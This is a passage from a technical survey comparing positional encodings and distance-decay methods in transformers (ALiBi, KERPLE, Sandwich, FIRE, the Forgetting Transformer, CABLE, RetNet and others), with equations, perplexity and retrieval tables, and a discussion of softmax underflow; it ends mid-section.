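*KERPLE*'s logarithmic form resembles the bias that T5 learns. Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers*, write out T5's rule for sorting distances into buckets. With 32 buckets and a maximum distance of 128, each distance from 0 to 15 has its own bucket. From 16 up to the maximum, the bucket number is

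$$16 + \left\lfloor 16\,\frac{\ln(d/16)}{\ln(128/16)} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. A distance of 20 gives 16 + 1 = 17, and a distance of 100 gives 16 + 14 = 30. Each bucket in this range starts about 14% farther away than the one before. Bucket 16 holds distances 16 to 18, bucket 30 holds 99 to 112, and bucket 31 holds everything from 113 on.

If the learned bias dropped by the same amount from each bucket to the next, it would fall in steps that approximate a logarithm of distance. A drop of 0.1 per bucket corresponds to an $r_1$ of about 0.77. But T5 need not learn this pattern, and its bias is constant from a distance of 113 tokens onward. The total weight of distant tokens then grows in proportion to the length of the text, as it does with no penalty.

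### Slopes on different scales

Exponents from different papers should be compared carefully, because the papers don't all add the bias at the same point. Press and colleagues divide only the dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}$. *KERPLE*'s main equation divides the sum of the dot product and the bias, although an appendix leaves the bias undivided. With 64-dimensional keys the divisor is 8, so under the main equation the boundary between stable and draining weights is at a learned $r_1$ of 8 instead of 1.

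The paper by Chi and colleagues that introduced Sandwich is similarly ambiguous. Its equations divide ALiBi's penalty along with the rest of the attention score, which would reduce the gentlest slope from 1/256 to 1/2,048. A head with that slope would put 37% of its weight beyond 2,048 tokens. But the paper's ALiBi perplexities don't change between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, so the code probably added the penalty after the division, as in the original ALiBi.

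### Sandwich: the sinusoidal product as a bias

Chi and colleagues built Sandwich from the sinusoidal vectors of the first transformer. They dropped the terms that mix position with content, removed the learned matrices from the positional term, and added what remained to each attention score as a bias. For head number $n$ out of $H$, it is

$$\frac{1}{h}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{64}\cos\frac{d}{10000^{t/64}} - 64\right), \qquad h = \frac{8n}{H}$$

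The bias is 0 at distance zero and falls as the waves drift out of step. A larger $h$ compresses the curve more, so heads with a large $h$ have a gentler penalty. Sandwich has no learned parameters, but the number of waves was chosen by experiment, and more waves make the penalty steeper.

For $h = 8$, the Sandwich paper fits the curve $-0.825\,\ln(1+d) - 0.8$. The constant 0.8 cancels in the softmax, leaving a power law with an exponent of 0.825. The paper therefore describes Sandwich as a special case of KERPLE, which holds with $r_1 = 0.825$ if KERPLE's bias is undivided. If the bias is divided, $r_1$ would have to be 6.6.

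Other heads use the same curve with a different divisor, so their exponents are about $6.6/h$. In a 12-head model these run from 9.9 down to 0.825, and only the three heads with the gentlest penalties have exponents below 1. At extremely long distances the fit fails because the waves cancel, and the penalty in the gentlest head stops growing and hovers around 8.

The next table gives perplexities on scientific papers in Chi and colleagues' fixed-token test, for models trained at a length of 512 tokens. "Log fit" is a version of Sandwich that uses the fitted curve instead of the cosines.

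| Tokens of context | ALiBi | Sandwich | Log fit | KERPLE | T5's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.25 | 5.27 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.16 |
| 1,024 | 5.41 | 5.05 | 5.13 | 4.95 | 4.91 |
| 2,048 | 5.58 | 5.02 | 5.15 | 4.83 | 4.92 |
| 4,096 | 5.58 | 5.15 | 5.33 | 4.84 | 5.35 |
| 8,192 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.45 | 4.90 | 6.74 |

All four flattening penalties gain from text beyond the training length, but ALiBi does not. KERPLE does best at 2,048 tokens and beyond. KERPLE and the log fit have the same logarithmic shape, so the gap between them comes from KERPLE's learned values of $r_1$ and $r_2$. T5's bias performs very well up to 2,048 tokens and then deteriorates, as expected when its constant tail covers more and more tokens.

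The ranking was similar on computer code, but Sandwich compared less favourably on web pages. Its perplexity there was 23.5 at 512 tokens, 23.0 at 1,024 and 24.7 at 8,192. At 8,192 tokens, ALiBi's perplexity was 23.5, and KERPLE's was still the lowest of the three at 22.3.

Chi and colleagues attribute the gains to averaging. Once the penalty has levelled off, a head gives many distant tokens similar weights, so its output includes an average over them, which partly cancels random variation. The model can learn to use this average within 512 tokens and then apply it to a longer stretch. ALiBi allows little of this averaging because its penalty either removes distant tokens or, with very gentle slopes, spreads attention too far. On this account, perplexity eventually rises because averaging over too many tokens reintroduces noise.

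They didn't test this explanation directly, but another of their results supports it. When they limited the model's cache to the latest 2,048 tokens, Sandwich's perplexity at 8,192 tokens rose from 5.28 to 5.35 on scientific papers but fell from 24.7 to 24.1 on web pages. The distant tokens therefore improved predictions on the papers and worsened them on the web pages. They also found that about 60% of the total gradient still comes from the latest 512 tokens, so Sandwich has a strong recency bias too.

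### FIRE: distance as a fraction of the text

The biases so far depend only on distance, so a longer text always contains distances that training did not cover. Li and colleagues avoid this by measuring distance relative to the query's position. Their encoding, FIRE, computes the bias as

$$b_{ij} = f\!\left(\frac{\ln(1+c\,(i-j))}{\ln(1+c\,\max(T,i))}\right)$$

where $f$ is a small neural network with 32 units in each of its two hidden layers. The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the length of the text. Training also sets $c$ and the threshold $T$, below which the bias depends on distance alone. In the 125-million-parameter model, the thresholds settled between 1,200 and 1,600 tokens.

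With $c = 1$ and $T = 1{,}400$, a token 100 places back gives the fraction 4.62/7.24 = 0.64 at position 1,400. At position 8,192 it gives 4.62/9.01 = 0.51, the same value that a token 40 places back gives at position 1,400. Each head's range therefore grows as the text gets longer.

FIRE can reproduce T5's bias, ALiBi, KERPLE or Sandwich exactly up to any chosen length. The proof uses a different activation function or distance transformation for each, so it doesn't show that the version Li and colleagues trained could reproduce all four. It also doesn't cover lengths beyond the chosen one.

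They trained models on 2,048-token sequences of web text and measured perplexity in a single pass:

| Encoding | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 21.2 | 21.0 | 21.2 |
| KERPLE | 23.8 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| T5's bias | 21.4 | 22.1 | 24.1 |
| NoPE | 22.4 | 26.8 | 30.3 |
| RoPE | 21.5 | 29.2 | 33.8 |
| ALiBi | 24.9 | 31.1 | 34.4 |

ALiBi surprisingly did worst at all three lengths, and its perplexity rose by 38%, compared with about 6% in Chi and colleagues' test. Schröder and colleagues found similar problems in released models also trained at a length of 2,048. An unusual setting could be another cause. Li and colleagues don't list their slopes or show whether they divide the bias by $\sqrt{d_k}$, and dividing it would make the slopes eight times gentler.

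In versions without the threshold, removing the logarithm inside the fraction raised perplexity at 8,192 tokens from 21.9 to 28.1. The logarithm spreads small differences among nearby tokens over more of the range from 0 to 1, so the small network can distinguish between the last few tokens while treating distant ones much the same.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 8,192-token inputs from SCROLLS, a set of seven summarisation, question-answering and inference tasks on long documents. FIRE averaged 25.6 points, T5's bias and KERPLE 24.1 each, and ALiBi 15.1. Since the models had been fine-tuned on inputs of this length, unfamiliar distances can't explain most of ALiBi's deficit.

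In plots of the biases that FIRE learned, some heads favoured near tokens and others favoured distant ones. ALiBi and KERPLE can't favour distant tokens, because their penalties only grow with distance.

### Position as a prior

Bianchessi and colleagues, whose Bayesian Attention Mechanism appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, take the same freedom further. They treat an attention weight as the product of two probabilities, one for content and one for position:

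$$p_{ij} \propto e^{\text{content score}} \times e^{\text{position bias}}$$

The position factor acts as a prior that weights each token before the model compares content. NoPE's prior is uniform over all earlier tokens. ALiBi's is a Laplace distribution restricted to the current and earlier tokens, so it falls off exponentially with distance. Writing attention weights as a product of content and position factors only rewrites the softmax, but it suggests trying other distributions as the prior.

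They chose the generalised Gaussian, which gives the bias

$$b_{ij} = -\left|\frac{j-i-\mu}{\alpha}\right|^{\beta}$$

In most experiments $\mu$ is 0, and each head learns its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A $\beta$ of 1 gives ALiBi, 2 gives a normal distribution, and values below 1 give heavier tails. So far, the formula is the same as KERPLE's power form.

Training may also make $\beta$ negative, which is new. A negative $\beta$ no longer defines a valid probability distribution, but the model can still add the resulting biases to its attention scores. For example, a bias of $-8\,d^{-1/2}$ subtracts 8 from the score of the previous token, 1 from that of a token 64 positions back and 0.1 from that of a token 6,400 back, so the head nearly ignores nearby text. All heads started with a uniform prior, and many had a negative $\beta$ after training. In a sample prompt, one such head concentrated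 on a number that the model had to recall from hundreds of tokens earlier.

A head without a growing penalty has a different problem in long texts, because one relevant token has to compete with every other token in the softmax. If its score is 5 points above the rest, it gets 13% of the weight among 1,000 tokens and 0.15% among 100,000. Bianchessi and colleagues therefore combine their prior with Scalable Softmax, a method by Ken Nakanishi that multiplies all scores by $s \ln N$, where $s$ is learned. For a lead of $a$ points, the relevant token's weight becomes

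$$\frac{N^{sa}}{N^{sa} + N - 1}$$

which approaches 1 in long texts whenever $sa$ is greater than 1.

The main test was passkey retrieval, in which a model must repeat a five-digit number hidden in filler text. After training at a length of 512 tokens, a 120-million-parameter model with both the new prior and Scalable Softmax answered correctly every time up to 32,000 tokens and about 80% of the time at 256,000, or 500 times its training length. ALiBi, RoPE and NoPE failed at far shorter lengths even with Scalable Softmax, so Scalable Softmax alone can't explain the result. It did help, since the new prior didn't reach as far without it.

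Larger models initially did much worse. One with 1.1 billion parameters found nothing at 51,000 tokens, apparently because it had overfitted to its training length. After 256 more training steps on 1,024-token sequences, it was right every time at 51,000 tokens and 70% of the time at 512,000.

Harder retrieval tasks reduced the range considerably. In three tasks from RULER, a benchmark for long texts, a model must find a number hidden in repetitive filler, a number hidden in essays, or a long string of letters and digits hidden in essays. The table gives the accuracy of the 120-million-parameter models, all of which use Scalable Softmax.

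| Task | Encoding | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in filler | Generalised Gaussian | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| | RoPE | 100% | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| | ALiBi | 96% | 22% | 16% | 2% |
| Number in essays | Generalised Gaussian | 100% | 100% | 24% | 2% |
| | RoPE | 98% | 94% | 52% | 0% |
| | ALiBi | 100% | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| Long string in essays | Generalised Gaussian | 84% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
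| | RoPE | 28% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| | ALiBi | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper reports that its method beat every baseline on all of these tasks, but RoPE was twice as accurate as the method at finding a number in essays at 4,000 tokens. The 1.1-billion-parameter model did better on that task, with 82% accuracy at about 8,000 tokens, but it also dropped to 2% at about 33,000.

Perplexity barely reflects these differences. On web texts of up to 512 tokens, it was 22.26 for the generalised Gaussian model without Scalable Softmax and 22.18 for ALiBi, and it stayed low for both on much longer texts.

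## Decay rates computed from the text

The penalties described so far depend only on token positions. ALiBi lowers the score of a token 500 places back by the same amount whether the text in between continues one argument or runs through three unrelated articles. Several newer methods compute the decay rate from the text itself, so a head can stop attending to a topic as soon as it ends and keep attending to the start of a long one.

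ALiBi multiplies a token's unnormalised weight by a factor of $e^{-m}$ for each additional token of distance. Recurrent networks have long used such a factor, the forget gate, to control how much of the past they keep at each step. In effect, ALiBi gives each head a forget gate with a fixed value.

### The Forgetting Transformer

Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, let the gate vary from token to token. Each head computes a gate for token $t$ from that token's vector $x_t$:

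$$f_t = \sigma(w \cdot x_t + b)$$

Training sets $w$ and $b$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The attention score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ is then

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \sum_{l=j+1}^{i} \ln f_l$$

The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the sum acts as a penalty. If every gate in a head equals $e^{-m}$, the sum is $-m(i-j)$, and the model reduces exactly to ALiBi, as *Group Representational Position Encoding* (2025) also shows.

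The next table uses invented gate values for the text "storm passed recipe add two eggs", where the topic changes at "recipe". The query token is "eggs".

| Token | Gate | Penalty | Factor on weight | ALiBi's factor at m = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| storm | 0.99 | 4.65 | 0.0096 | 0.082 |
| passed | 0.99 | 4.64 | 0.0097 | 0.135 |
| recipe | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.970 | 0.223 |
| add | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.980 | 0.368 |
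| two | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.607 |
| eggs | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A gate reduces the weight of every token before its own, but not the weight of its own token. The low gate at "recipe" therefore cuts the two words about the weather to about 1% of their weight, while "recipe" keeps 97%. ALiBi applies the same decay at the topic change as at any other step.

Gates close to 1 can preserve much of a distant token's weight. If 1,000 gates in a row are 0.999, the token before them keeps 37% of its unnormalised weight, compared with 2% over the same distance in the ALiBi head with the smallest slope. A single gate of 0.01 among them would reduce the 37% to 0.37%.

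The penalty still never shrinks with distance, so a head can't penalize the last paragraph without penalizing the one before it at least as much. A low gate at a change of topic therefore lowers the scores of everything in the old topic, including a name that matters later. The name can still receive weight if its content match is strong, since a gate of 0.01 subtracts only 4.6 from the score. Another head's gates may also have stayed high at that point.

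The method adds little computation because each head stores a running total of its log gates, and the penalty between two tokens is the difference between the totals at those tokens.

### Results against RoPE and ALiBi

Lin and colleagues compared the gate with RoPE in two designs. One follows the Llama language models. The other, called Pro, borrows several components from recurrent networks, including a step that mixes each key and value with those of the preceding token. The models had 360 million parameters and were trained on sequences of 16,384 tokens, and the table gives perplexity at that length.

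| Source of position information | Llama design | Pro design |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gate nor RoPE | 29.30 | 7.40 |
| RoPE | 7.49 | 6.82 |
| Forget gate | 7.25 | 6.62 |
| Both | 7.19 | 6.63 |

The gate performed better than RoPE in both designs, and adding RoPE to the gate helped slightly in one and not at all in the other. Using the Pro design helped more than changing the encoding did. The Pro design also performed far better than the other design without any positional encoding, probably in part because mixing neighbouring keys and values already gives the model some information about local order.

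To test ALiBi, Lin and colleagues fixed each head's gate at one value. They also tried gates that were learned in training but stayed the same for every token. In both versions, the steepest slope started at 1/2, and they tried several values for the gentlest. Gates computed from the text had the lowest loss in every comparison, but the paper presents these results only as curves.

In the main experiment, models with 760 million parameters trained on 48 billion tokens at a length of 16,384 tokens and then processed texts of 65,536 tokens. The Forgetting Transformer had lower loss than the RoPE model within the training length and beyond it. Its advantage increased with longer training lengths and decreased with larger models. In a separate test with a training length of 2,048 tokens, the gate helped the Llama design only on longer texts.

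Lin and colleagues also hid a sentence about what to do in San Francisco inside irrelevant text and asked for it at the end. Within the training length, the Forgetting Transformer found it almost every time, so the gate's recency bias did not prevent retrieval. RoPE models did equally well when the hidden sentence included the question, but sometimes failed when it did not. Beyond the training length, performance depended on the learning rate and the amount of training, and longer training often made results worse. Lin and colleagues suspect that the models gradually overfit to their training length.

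The formula sets no minimum decay rate. A head whose gates average 0.9999 keeps 19% of a token's unnormalised weight after 16,384 tokens, so in a longer text it spreads its attention over many more tokens than it did in training. ALiBi's fixed slopes prevent this.

Shin (2026), in *Forget Attention*, tested the method independently with smaller models and a training length of 2,048 tokens. The gate alone gave about the same loss as RoPE alone. Adding RoPE to the gate lowered perplexity by about 1% but made retrieval worse. At 152 million parameters, the gate-only model found 91% of hidden five-digit numbers at 2,048 tokens, compared with 70% for the gate with RoPE and 63% for RoPE alone. At 4,096 tokens, the figures were 37%, 4% and 0%, and at 8,192 the gate-only model found only 2%.

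Shin also tested whether the models benefited from distant text by scoring the same tokens with the full context and with only the latest 2,048 tokens. The full context raised the gated model's perplexity by about 6% and multiplied the RoPE model's by about 64. A gate computed from the text therefore limited the harm from distant text but did not help the model benefit from it, much like ALiBi in Chi and colleagues' fixed-token test.

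### Which heads forget

Fast-forgetting heads waste computation on tokens whose weight is practically zero. Lin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Computation Pruning for the Forgetting Transformer*, skip that work without changing the output noticeably. If no content score can be larger than $U$ or smaller than $-U$, and the text has $N$ tokens, the model can ignore every token whose penalty exceeds

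$$2U + \ln N + 10$$

The current token has no penalty, so an ignored token's weight is at most $e^{2U}$ times its decay factor. Beyond the threshold, this bound is less than $e^{-10}/N$, so all ignored tokens together receive less than 0.005% of the weight.

The method removed about 70% of the attention computation and sped up training by roughly 10% to 35%, with no loss of quality. In a 760-million-parameter model, most trained heads were either local, with nearly all their computation skipped, or global, with little or none skipped. More than half of all heads were local, including every head in the first two layers. ALiBi assigns every layer the same evenly spaced series of ranges, so its heads can't form these two groups.

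### CABLE

CABLE, which Veisi, Amirzadeh and Mansourian (2025), in *Context-aware Biases for Length Extrapolation*, presented at the EMNLP conference, uses the text to stretch or shrink distance. Each token $l$ contributes a step $c_l$, which is zero or positive, and the query contributes a weight $g_i$. The penalty is

$$g_i \sum_{l=j+1}^{i} c_l$$

If every step is 1 and the weight is $m$, this is ALiBi. A step of $c$ has the same effect as a gate of $e^{-c}$, so CABLE resembles the Forgetting Transformer. However, a step can be exactly zero, so that the token adds no distance, whereas a sigmoid gate only approaches the equivalent value of 1. The query can also scale the distance penalty in CABLE. If the steps between two tokens add up to 4, a query with a weight of 1 subtracts 4 from the attention score, and one with a weight of 0.1 subtracts 0.4. The same head can therefore attend to nearby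 tokens for one word and far back for the next.

The table gives perplexities on educational web pages for models with 334 million parameters and a training length of 1,024.

| Encoding | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 15,360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CABLE | 16.52 | 15.97 | 15.34 | 15.41 |
| CABLE without query weights | 16.73 | 16.24 | 15.79 | 16.03 |
| ALiBi | 16.79 | 16.56 | 16.67 | 17.46 |
| KERPLE | 16.70 | 16.28 | 16.78 | 26.13 |
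| RoPE | 16.89 | 38.95 | 146.72 | 691.90 |

CABLE's perplexity falls as texts get longer, which could partly reflect the early token curse. But that effect can't explain CABLE's lead over ALiBi at equal lengths, which grows from 1.6% at 1,024 tokens to about 12% at 15,360. The query weights account for a good part of this lead. On WikiText-103, with a 44-million-parameter model, the lead grew less, from 1.8% at the training length (perplexity of 22.32 against 22.74) to 4.6% at 15,360 tokens (20.33 against 21.30). RoPE was slightly better than both at the training length, with a perplexity of 22.26.

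Veisi and colleagues also trained BERT encoders on 512-token sequences and used them to find relevant documents in a collection of long texts. At 16,384 tokens, CABLE scored 25.1 on a 100-point measure of ranking quality, ALiBi 23.4 and RoPE 0.1. CABLE and ALiBi both improved steadily beyond 1,024 tokens, so their distance penalties did not prevent these encoders from using long documents. In models with few layers, a logarithmic version of CABLE's penalty gave lower perplexity, possibly because there are fewer layers to pass distant information along.

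### The same decay without a softmax

Exponential decay also appears in layers that store no list of earlier tokens. In RetNet, by Sun, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Retentive Network*, each head keeps a table of numbers, its state, and updates it at every token. With queries, keys and values written as rows, and leaving aside a rotation explained below, the update and output are

$$S_i = \gamma S_{i-1} + k_i^{\top} v_i, \qquad o_i = q_i S_i$$

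At each token, the head multiplies the old state by a constant $\gamma$, adds the product of the new token's key and value, and multiplies the result by the query to get its output. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1/2, every query and key is 1, and the values are 8, 4 and 2. The state is first 8, then 4 + 4 = 8, then 4 + 2 = 6. The first token's value of 8 has been halved twice by then, so it contributes 2 of the 6.

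Writing out all the steps gives

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \gamma^{\,i-j}\,(q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j$$

If $\gamma = e^{-m}$, RetNet's factor $\gamma^{i-j}$ equals ALiBi's $e^{-md}$. ALiBi multiplies the exponential of the content score by this factor and then divides by the total, whereas RetNet multiplies the dot product itself. RetNet's query can therefore move outside the sum, leaving a single table, the state, that every later query can use. The exponential in the softmax prevents this step, so ordinary attention has to keep each key and value.

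In their language-model experiments, Sun and colleagues used values of $\gamma$ from 1 − 1/32 to 1 − 1/512, which correspond to half-lives of 22 to 354 tokens. ALiBi's half-lives range from 1.4 to 177 tokens. RetNet probably doesn't need very fast decay because it also rotates queries and keys as RoPE does, which provides information about local order.

Sun and colleagues derive this combination from a more general form that matches xPos, an earlier encoding for transformers. In xPos, each pair of entries in a query and key rotates with distance $d$, and its contribution to the dot product shrinks by a factor $\gamma^d$, with a separate $\gamma$ for each pair. Inside a softmax, this decay has the same weakness as other multiplied biases, because it raises a distant token's negative score towards zero.

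Later designs replaced the constant $\gamma$ with a gate computed from each token. Gated linear attention (GLA) has a separate gate for each key dimension, while Mamba-2 has one per head for the whole state. RetNet also has a gated successor. According to *DRetHTR* (2026), which presents a handwriting-recognition model, this successor uses a temperature setting to keep the gates close to 1 so that memory doesn't fade too fast. Lin and colleagues derived the Forgetting Transformer from gated linear attention by restoring the exponential, so *PaTH Attention* (2025) describes it as the softmax version of GLA and Mamba-2.

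### What a fixed-size state loses

A state's size doesn't grow with the text, so generating a token takes the same amount of compute and memory at any length. On texts of about 8,000 tokens, a RetNet with 7 billion parameters generated tokens 8.4 times as fast as a transformer and used 70% less memory.

The drawback is that tokens have to share space. Suppose a head with two-entry keys stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 3 under (0, 1). Without decay, its state is (5, 3), and the query (1, 0) returns 5. Storing the value 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8) changes the state to (11, 11). The same query now returns 11, and the head can no longer retrieve the 5 separately. A softmax head would still have all three keys, and with large enough scores it could put nearly all its weight on the first.

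Keys in Sun and colleagues' RetNet models have 256 entries, so at most 256 key directions can avoid interfering with each other. Each head's state holds 131,072 numbers, about as many as the keys and values of 171 tokens. Decay makes room for new tokens by shrinking the contributions of old ones, so these layers depend on forgetting in a way that ordinary attention does not.

In the Forgetting Transformer experiments, three recurrent models (Mamba-2, HGRN2 and DeltaNet) stopped benefiting from additional context after about 10,000 tokens, although their training length was 16,384. They also did poorly at finding the San Francisco sentence, even within the training length. In Shin's results, little of this weakness appeared in the average loss. At 369 million parameters, Mamba-3 had lower loss than the RoPE transformer but retrieved only 23% of the hidden numbers at the training length, while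 the transformer retrieved 81%.

*Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) points out that models with fixed-size states also have limits on length extrapolation, and improved Mamba-2's results on longer texts by changing how the model was trained.

### Adding a rotation computed from the text

A gate can only shrink an earlier token's contribution. Selective RoPE, by Movahedi and colleagues, leaves this decay to the underlying model's gates and makes the rotation depend on the text as well. Ordinary RoPE turns a given pair of entries by the same angle at every token. In Selective RoPE, the network computes an angle for each token, and the total turn between two tokens is the sum of the angles in between.

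Movahedi and colleagues argue that a good sequence model needs both rotation and decay. Rotation encodes order without weakening anything, but a fixed-size state that only rotates never discards old information, and the text it has accumulated starts abruptly at the first token. In signal processing, such an abrupt edge smears one frequency into others, which is called spectral leakage, and engineers reduce it by tapering the signal towards its ends. Exponential decay provides a similar taper. They also derive an approximation in which softmax attention already performs random rotations that depend on the input. On their account, a transformer mainly lacks decay, which would explain why adding a forget gate helps.

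With Selective RoPE, a head can track parity, which is whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. It makes a half turn at each 1 and none at each 0, so its final direction gives the answer. RoPE turns by the same amount at both digits, and a positive gate can't reverse a direction. With Selective RoPE, a one-layer transformer solved the task on strings up to slightly beyond its training length, and a GLA model solved it on longer strings too. On six tests of storage and recall, GLA averaged 65.9% without an encoding, 72.5% with RoPE and 73.2% with the best version of Selective RoPE.

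The gains in language modelling were less consistent. Adding Selective RoPE to a Forgetting Transformer with 370 million parameters raised average accuracy on standard tasks from 45.3% to 46.1%, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 25.52 to 33.87. In a GLA model with 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 18.18 to 17.87 and accuracy fell from 55.2% to 54.6%. Movahedi and colleagues did not test language models with Selective RoPE on texts longer than the training length.

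Shin did so for a related design called SISA. It keeps the forget gate and adds to the attention score a second dot product of separate vectors, which rotate and decay at rates computed from the text. At 152 million parameters, SISA retrieved 86% of the hidden numbers at twice the training length and 41% at four times, compared with 37% and 2% for the gated model. Text beyond the training length lowered SISA's perplexity by about 2%. In a smaller model, removing the rotation but keeping the decay eliminated that gain. Shin suggests that the rotation handles local order and the gate handles long distances.

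PaTH attention replaces rotation with a more general transformation computed from each token. Its designers also combined it with the forget gate. According to *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026), this combination gave PaTH's strongest results, and performance stayed flat on longer texts. The designers also tried multiplying the content score by the accumulated decay inside the softmax, but Shin reports that this did much worse than the forget gate in their preliminary tests. Press and colleagues had also found that adding a distance bias worked better than multiplying by it.

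### Language models that mix both kinds of layer

Recent language models with decaying states usually combine these states with softmax attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) cites examples including IBM's Granite 4.0, Nvidia's Nemotron-H and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, all from 2025, and the earlier Jamba and Samba.

Kimi Linear places three linear-attention layers before each full-attention layer and leaves RoPE out of the full-attention layers. *FG²-GDN* (2026) adopts both choices in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The recurrent linear-attention layers then provide all explicit information about order. Their decay introduces recency bias, while the full-attention layers can attend to distant tokens without a distance penalty.

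*Who Asks, Who Answers* finds that in hybrid models with Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet layers, linear attention helps build the query that softmax attention uses to look up stored information.

The benefit depends on how far back the attention layers can reach. Samba alternates Mamba layers with attention layers limited to a window, which was 2,048 tokens in Shin's tests. At 152 million parameters, it retrieved 95% of the hidden numbers at 2,048 tokens but only 22% at 4,096. At the longer length, many of the numbers lay outside the window, so information about them could reach the answer only through the recurrent state or step by step through several layers.

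## Retrieving distant facts, and heads that go blind

A model's perplexity can stay flat on a long text even if the model ignores most of it. To test whether a model can use distant text, researchers hide a fact in a long input and ask for it at the end.

### Tests with a hidden fact

In a passkey test, the model must retrieve a random number from filler text. Schröder and colleagues state the number twice at the start, repeat a few sentences about green grass and blue sky until the text is long enough, and end with "The pass key is" for the model to complete. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a sentence containing a secret code is placed somewhere in an ordinary document. According to *LongEmbed* (2024), the essay text used in this test makes it harder than the passkey test. In a multi-key version, the document contains several labelled codes and the model must retrieve one of them.

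A model can't infer a random five-digit number from the last few sentences, and a blind guess is right once in 100,000 tries. Such failures barely change perplexity because it averages over every token. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a distant fact, and a model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 if it can find the fact and 0.001 if it can't. Missing the fact each time raises the average negative log probability by only ln(900)/1,000, or 0.0068, which would raise a perplexity of 20 to about 20.14.

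Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, showed the gap between perplexity and retrieval in a RoPE model. They applied YaRN, which slows RoPE's rotations so that longer texts produce familiar angles, and ran the model on texts up to twice its training length without further training. Perplexity stayed flat, but retrieval was about as poor as when they cut off the older half of the text. They attribute the poor retrieval to YaRN slowing the slowest-rotating pairs of dimensions most, since the heads that match content over long distances rely on those pairs.

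A model that attends to only a small part of the text at a time can still retrieve distant facts if it can select which part. *LongHeads* (2024) compares LM-Infinite, which relies on a local window, with a method whose heads select the parts of the text they attend to. LM-Infinite had low perplexity at 32,000 tokens but found only about 10% of passkeys. With the other method, heads attended to about 2,000 tokens at a time and found every passkey at 128,000 tokens.

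ALiBi's results look much like those of a fixed window. Bianchessi and colleagues trained models on 512-token sequences, including a RoPE model with sliding-window attention whose perplexity on long texts was close to ALiBi's. The table shows how often each model found a number in repetitive filler. The last row gives the share of the text within the final 512 tokens.

| Tokens | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
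|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALiBi with Scalable Softmax | 96% | 26% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 10% |
| RoPE with a sliding window | 40% | 22% | 24% | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| Share of text in the latest 512 tokens | 51% | 34% | 26% | 17% | 13% | 9% |

From 1,500 tokens on, both models do about as well as a model that finds the number only when it is in the last 512 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, ALiBi does far better than that, so it can retrieve the number from somewhat farther back than its training length.

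These tests are fairly easy to pass. *RULER* (2024) tested 17 long-context models on texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. As the texts grew, models with perfect scores on the simple needle test got worse at nearly all the other tasks, such as following a chain of references or combining information from many places.

### When a weight becomes exactly zero

ALiBi's penalty grows without limit, but a computer can't store arbitrarily small numbers. If a token's score is low enough, e to the power of that score rounds to exactly zero, which is called underflow. Schröder and colleagues call a head blind to the tokens this affects. The BLOOM heads that attend almost exclusively to the first token have a different problem.

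Before applying the exponential, the software subtracts the highest score in the row from every score. The top token then has a score of 0, and the others have negative scores. If all content scores are equal, the top token is the current one, and every other score is just its distance penalty. With $\tau$ as the threshold below which the exponential fails, head $h$ goes blind at the distance

$$\delta_h = \frac{|\tau|}{m_h}$$

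BLOOM's 560-million-parameter version has 16 heads, with slopes from about 0.71 down to 1/256. The distance penalty reaches the blindness threshold at 124 tokens in the steepest head and at 22,358 in the gentlest. Across the 16 heads, 35.6% of all entries for a query at position 2,048 lie beyond that threshold.

The distances and the percentage come from slightly different thresholds. Language models often use a 16-bit number format called bf16, in which the exponential starts to lose precision at a score of −87.34 and reaches exact zero at −92.19. The two distances are based on −87.34, and the 35.6% is based on −92.19. Using −92.19 for the distances would give 130 and 23,600 tokens, and using −87.34 for the percentage would give 36.6%. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the exponential doesn't reach exact zero until −103.28.

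Differences in content scores change these limits. If a nearby token matches the query 10 points better than a distant one, the distant token needs 10 points less distance penalty to reach the threshold, so it gets there 14 tokens sooner in the steepest head and 2,560 tokens sooner in the gentlest.

Schröder and colleagues confirmed that underflow occurs in released ALiBi models. Underflow at least wastes computation. On texts of 2,048 tokens, the head with the steepest distance penalty computes about 88% of its scores for tokens more than 124 places back. A hard window would let the software skip those scores.

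It is less obvious whether blindness also harms the model, because the affected weights are negligible at much shorter distances than those at which they become zero. In the steepest head, the penalty reduces a token's unnormalised weight by a factor of ten thousand at 13 places back, and by a factor of about $10^{38}$ at 124 places.

Schröder and colleagues suspect the harm could occur during training. Unlike a tiny weight, a weight of exactly zero passes back no gradient, so a steep head might never learn to use distant text. They treated this as a separate question and did not test it. The difference seems unlikely to matter much, since the gradient through the softmax is proportional to the weight, and a gradient scaled by $10^{-38}$ would have almost no effect on what the head learns.

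### Removing the underflow

To measure the effect, Schröder and colleagues trained models with 148 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. Each model had 30 layers with nine heads per layer and a training length of 2,048 tokens. They ran each setting five times with different random seeds. They scored retrieval by the area under the accuracy curve, on a scale from 0 to 1, separately for texts within and beyond the training length.

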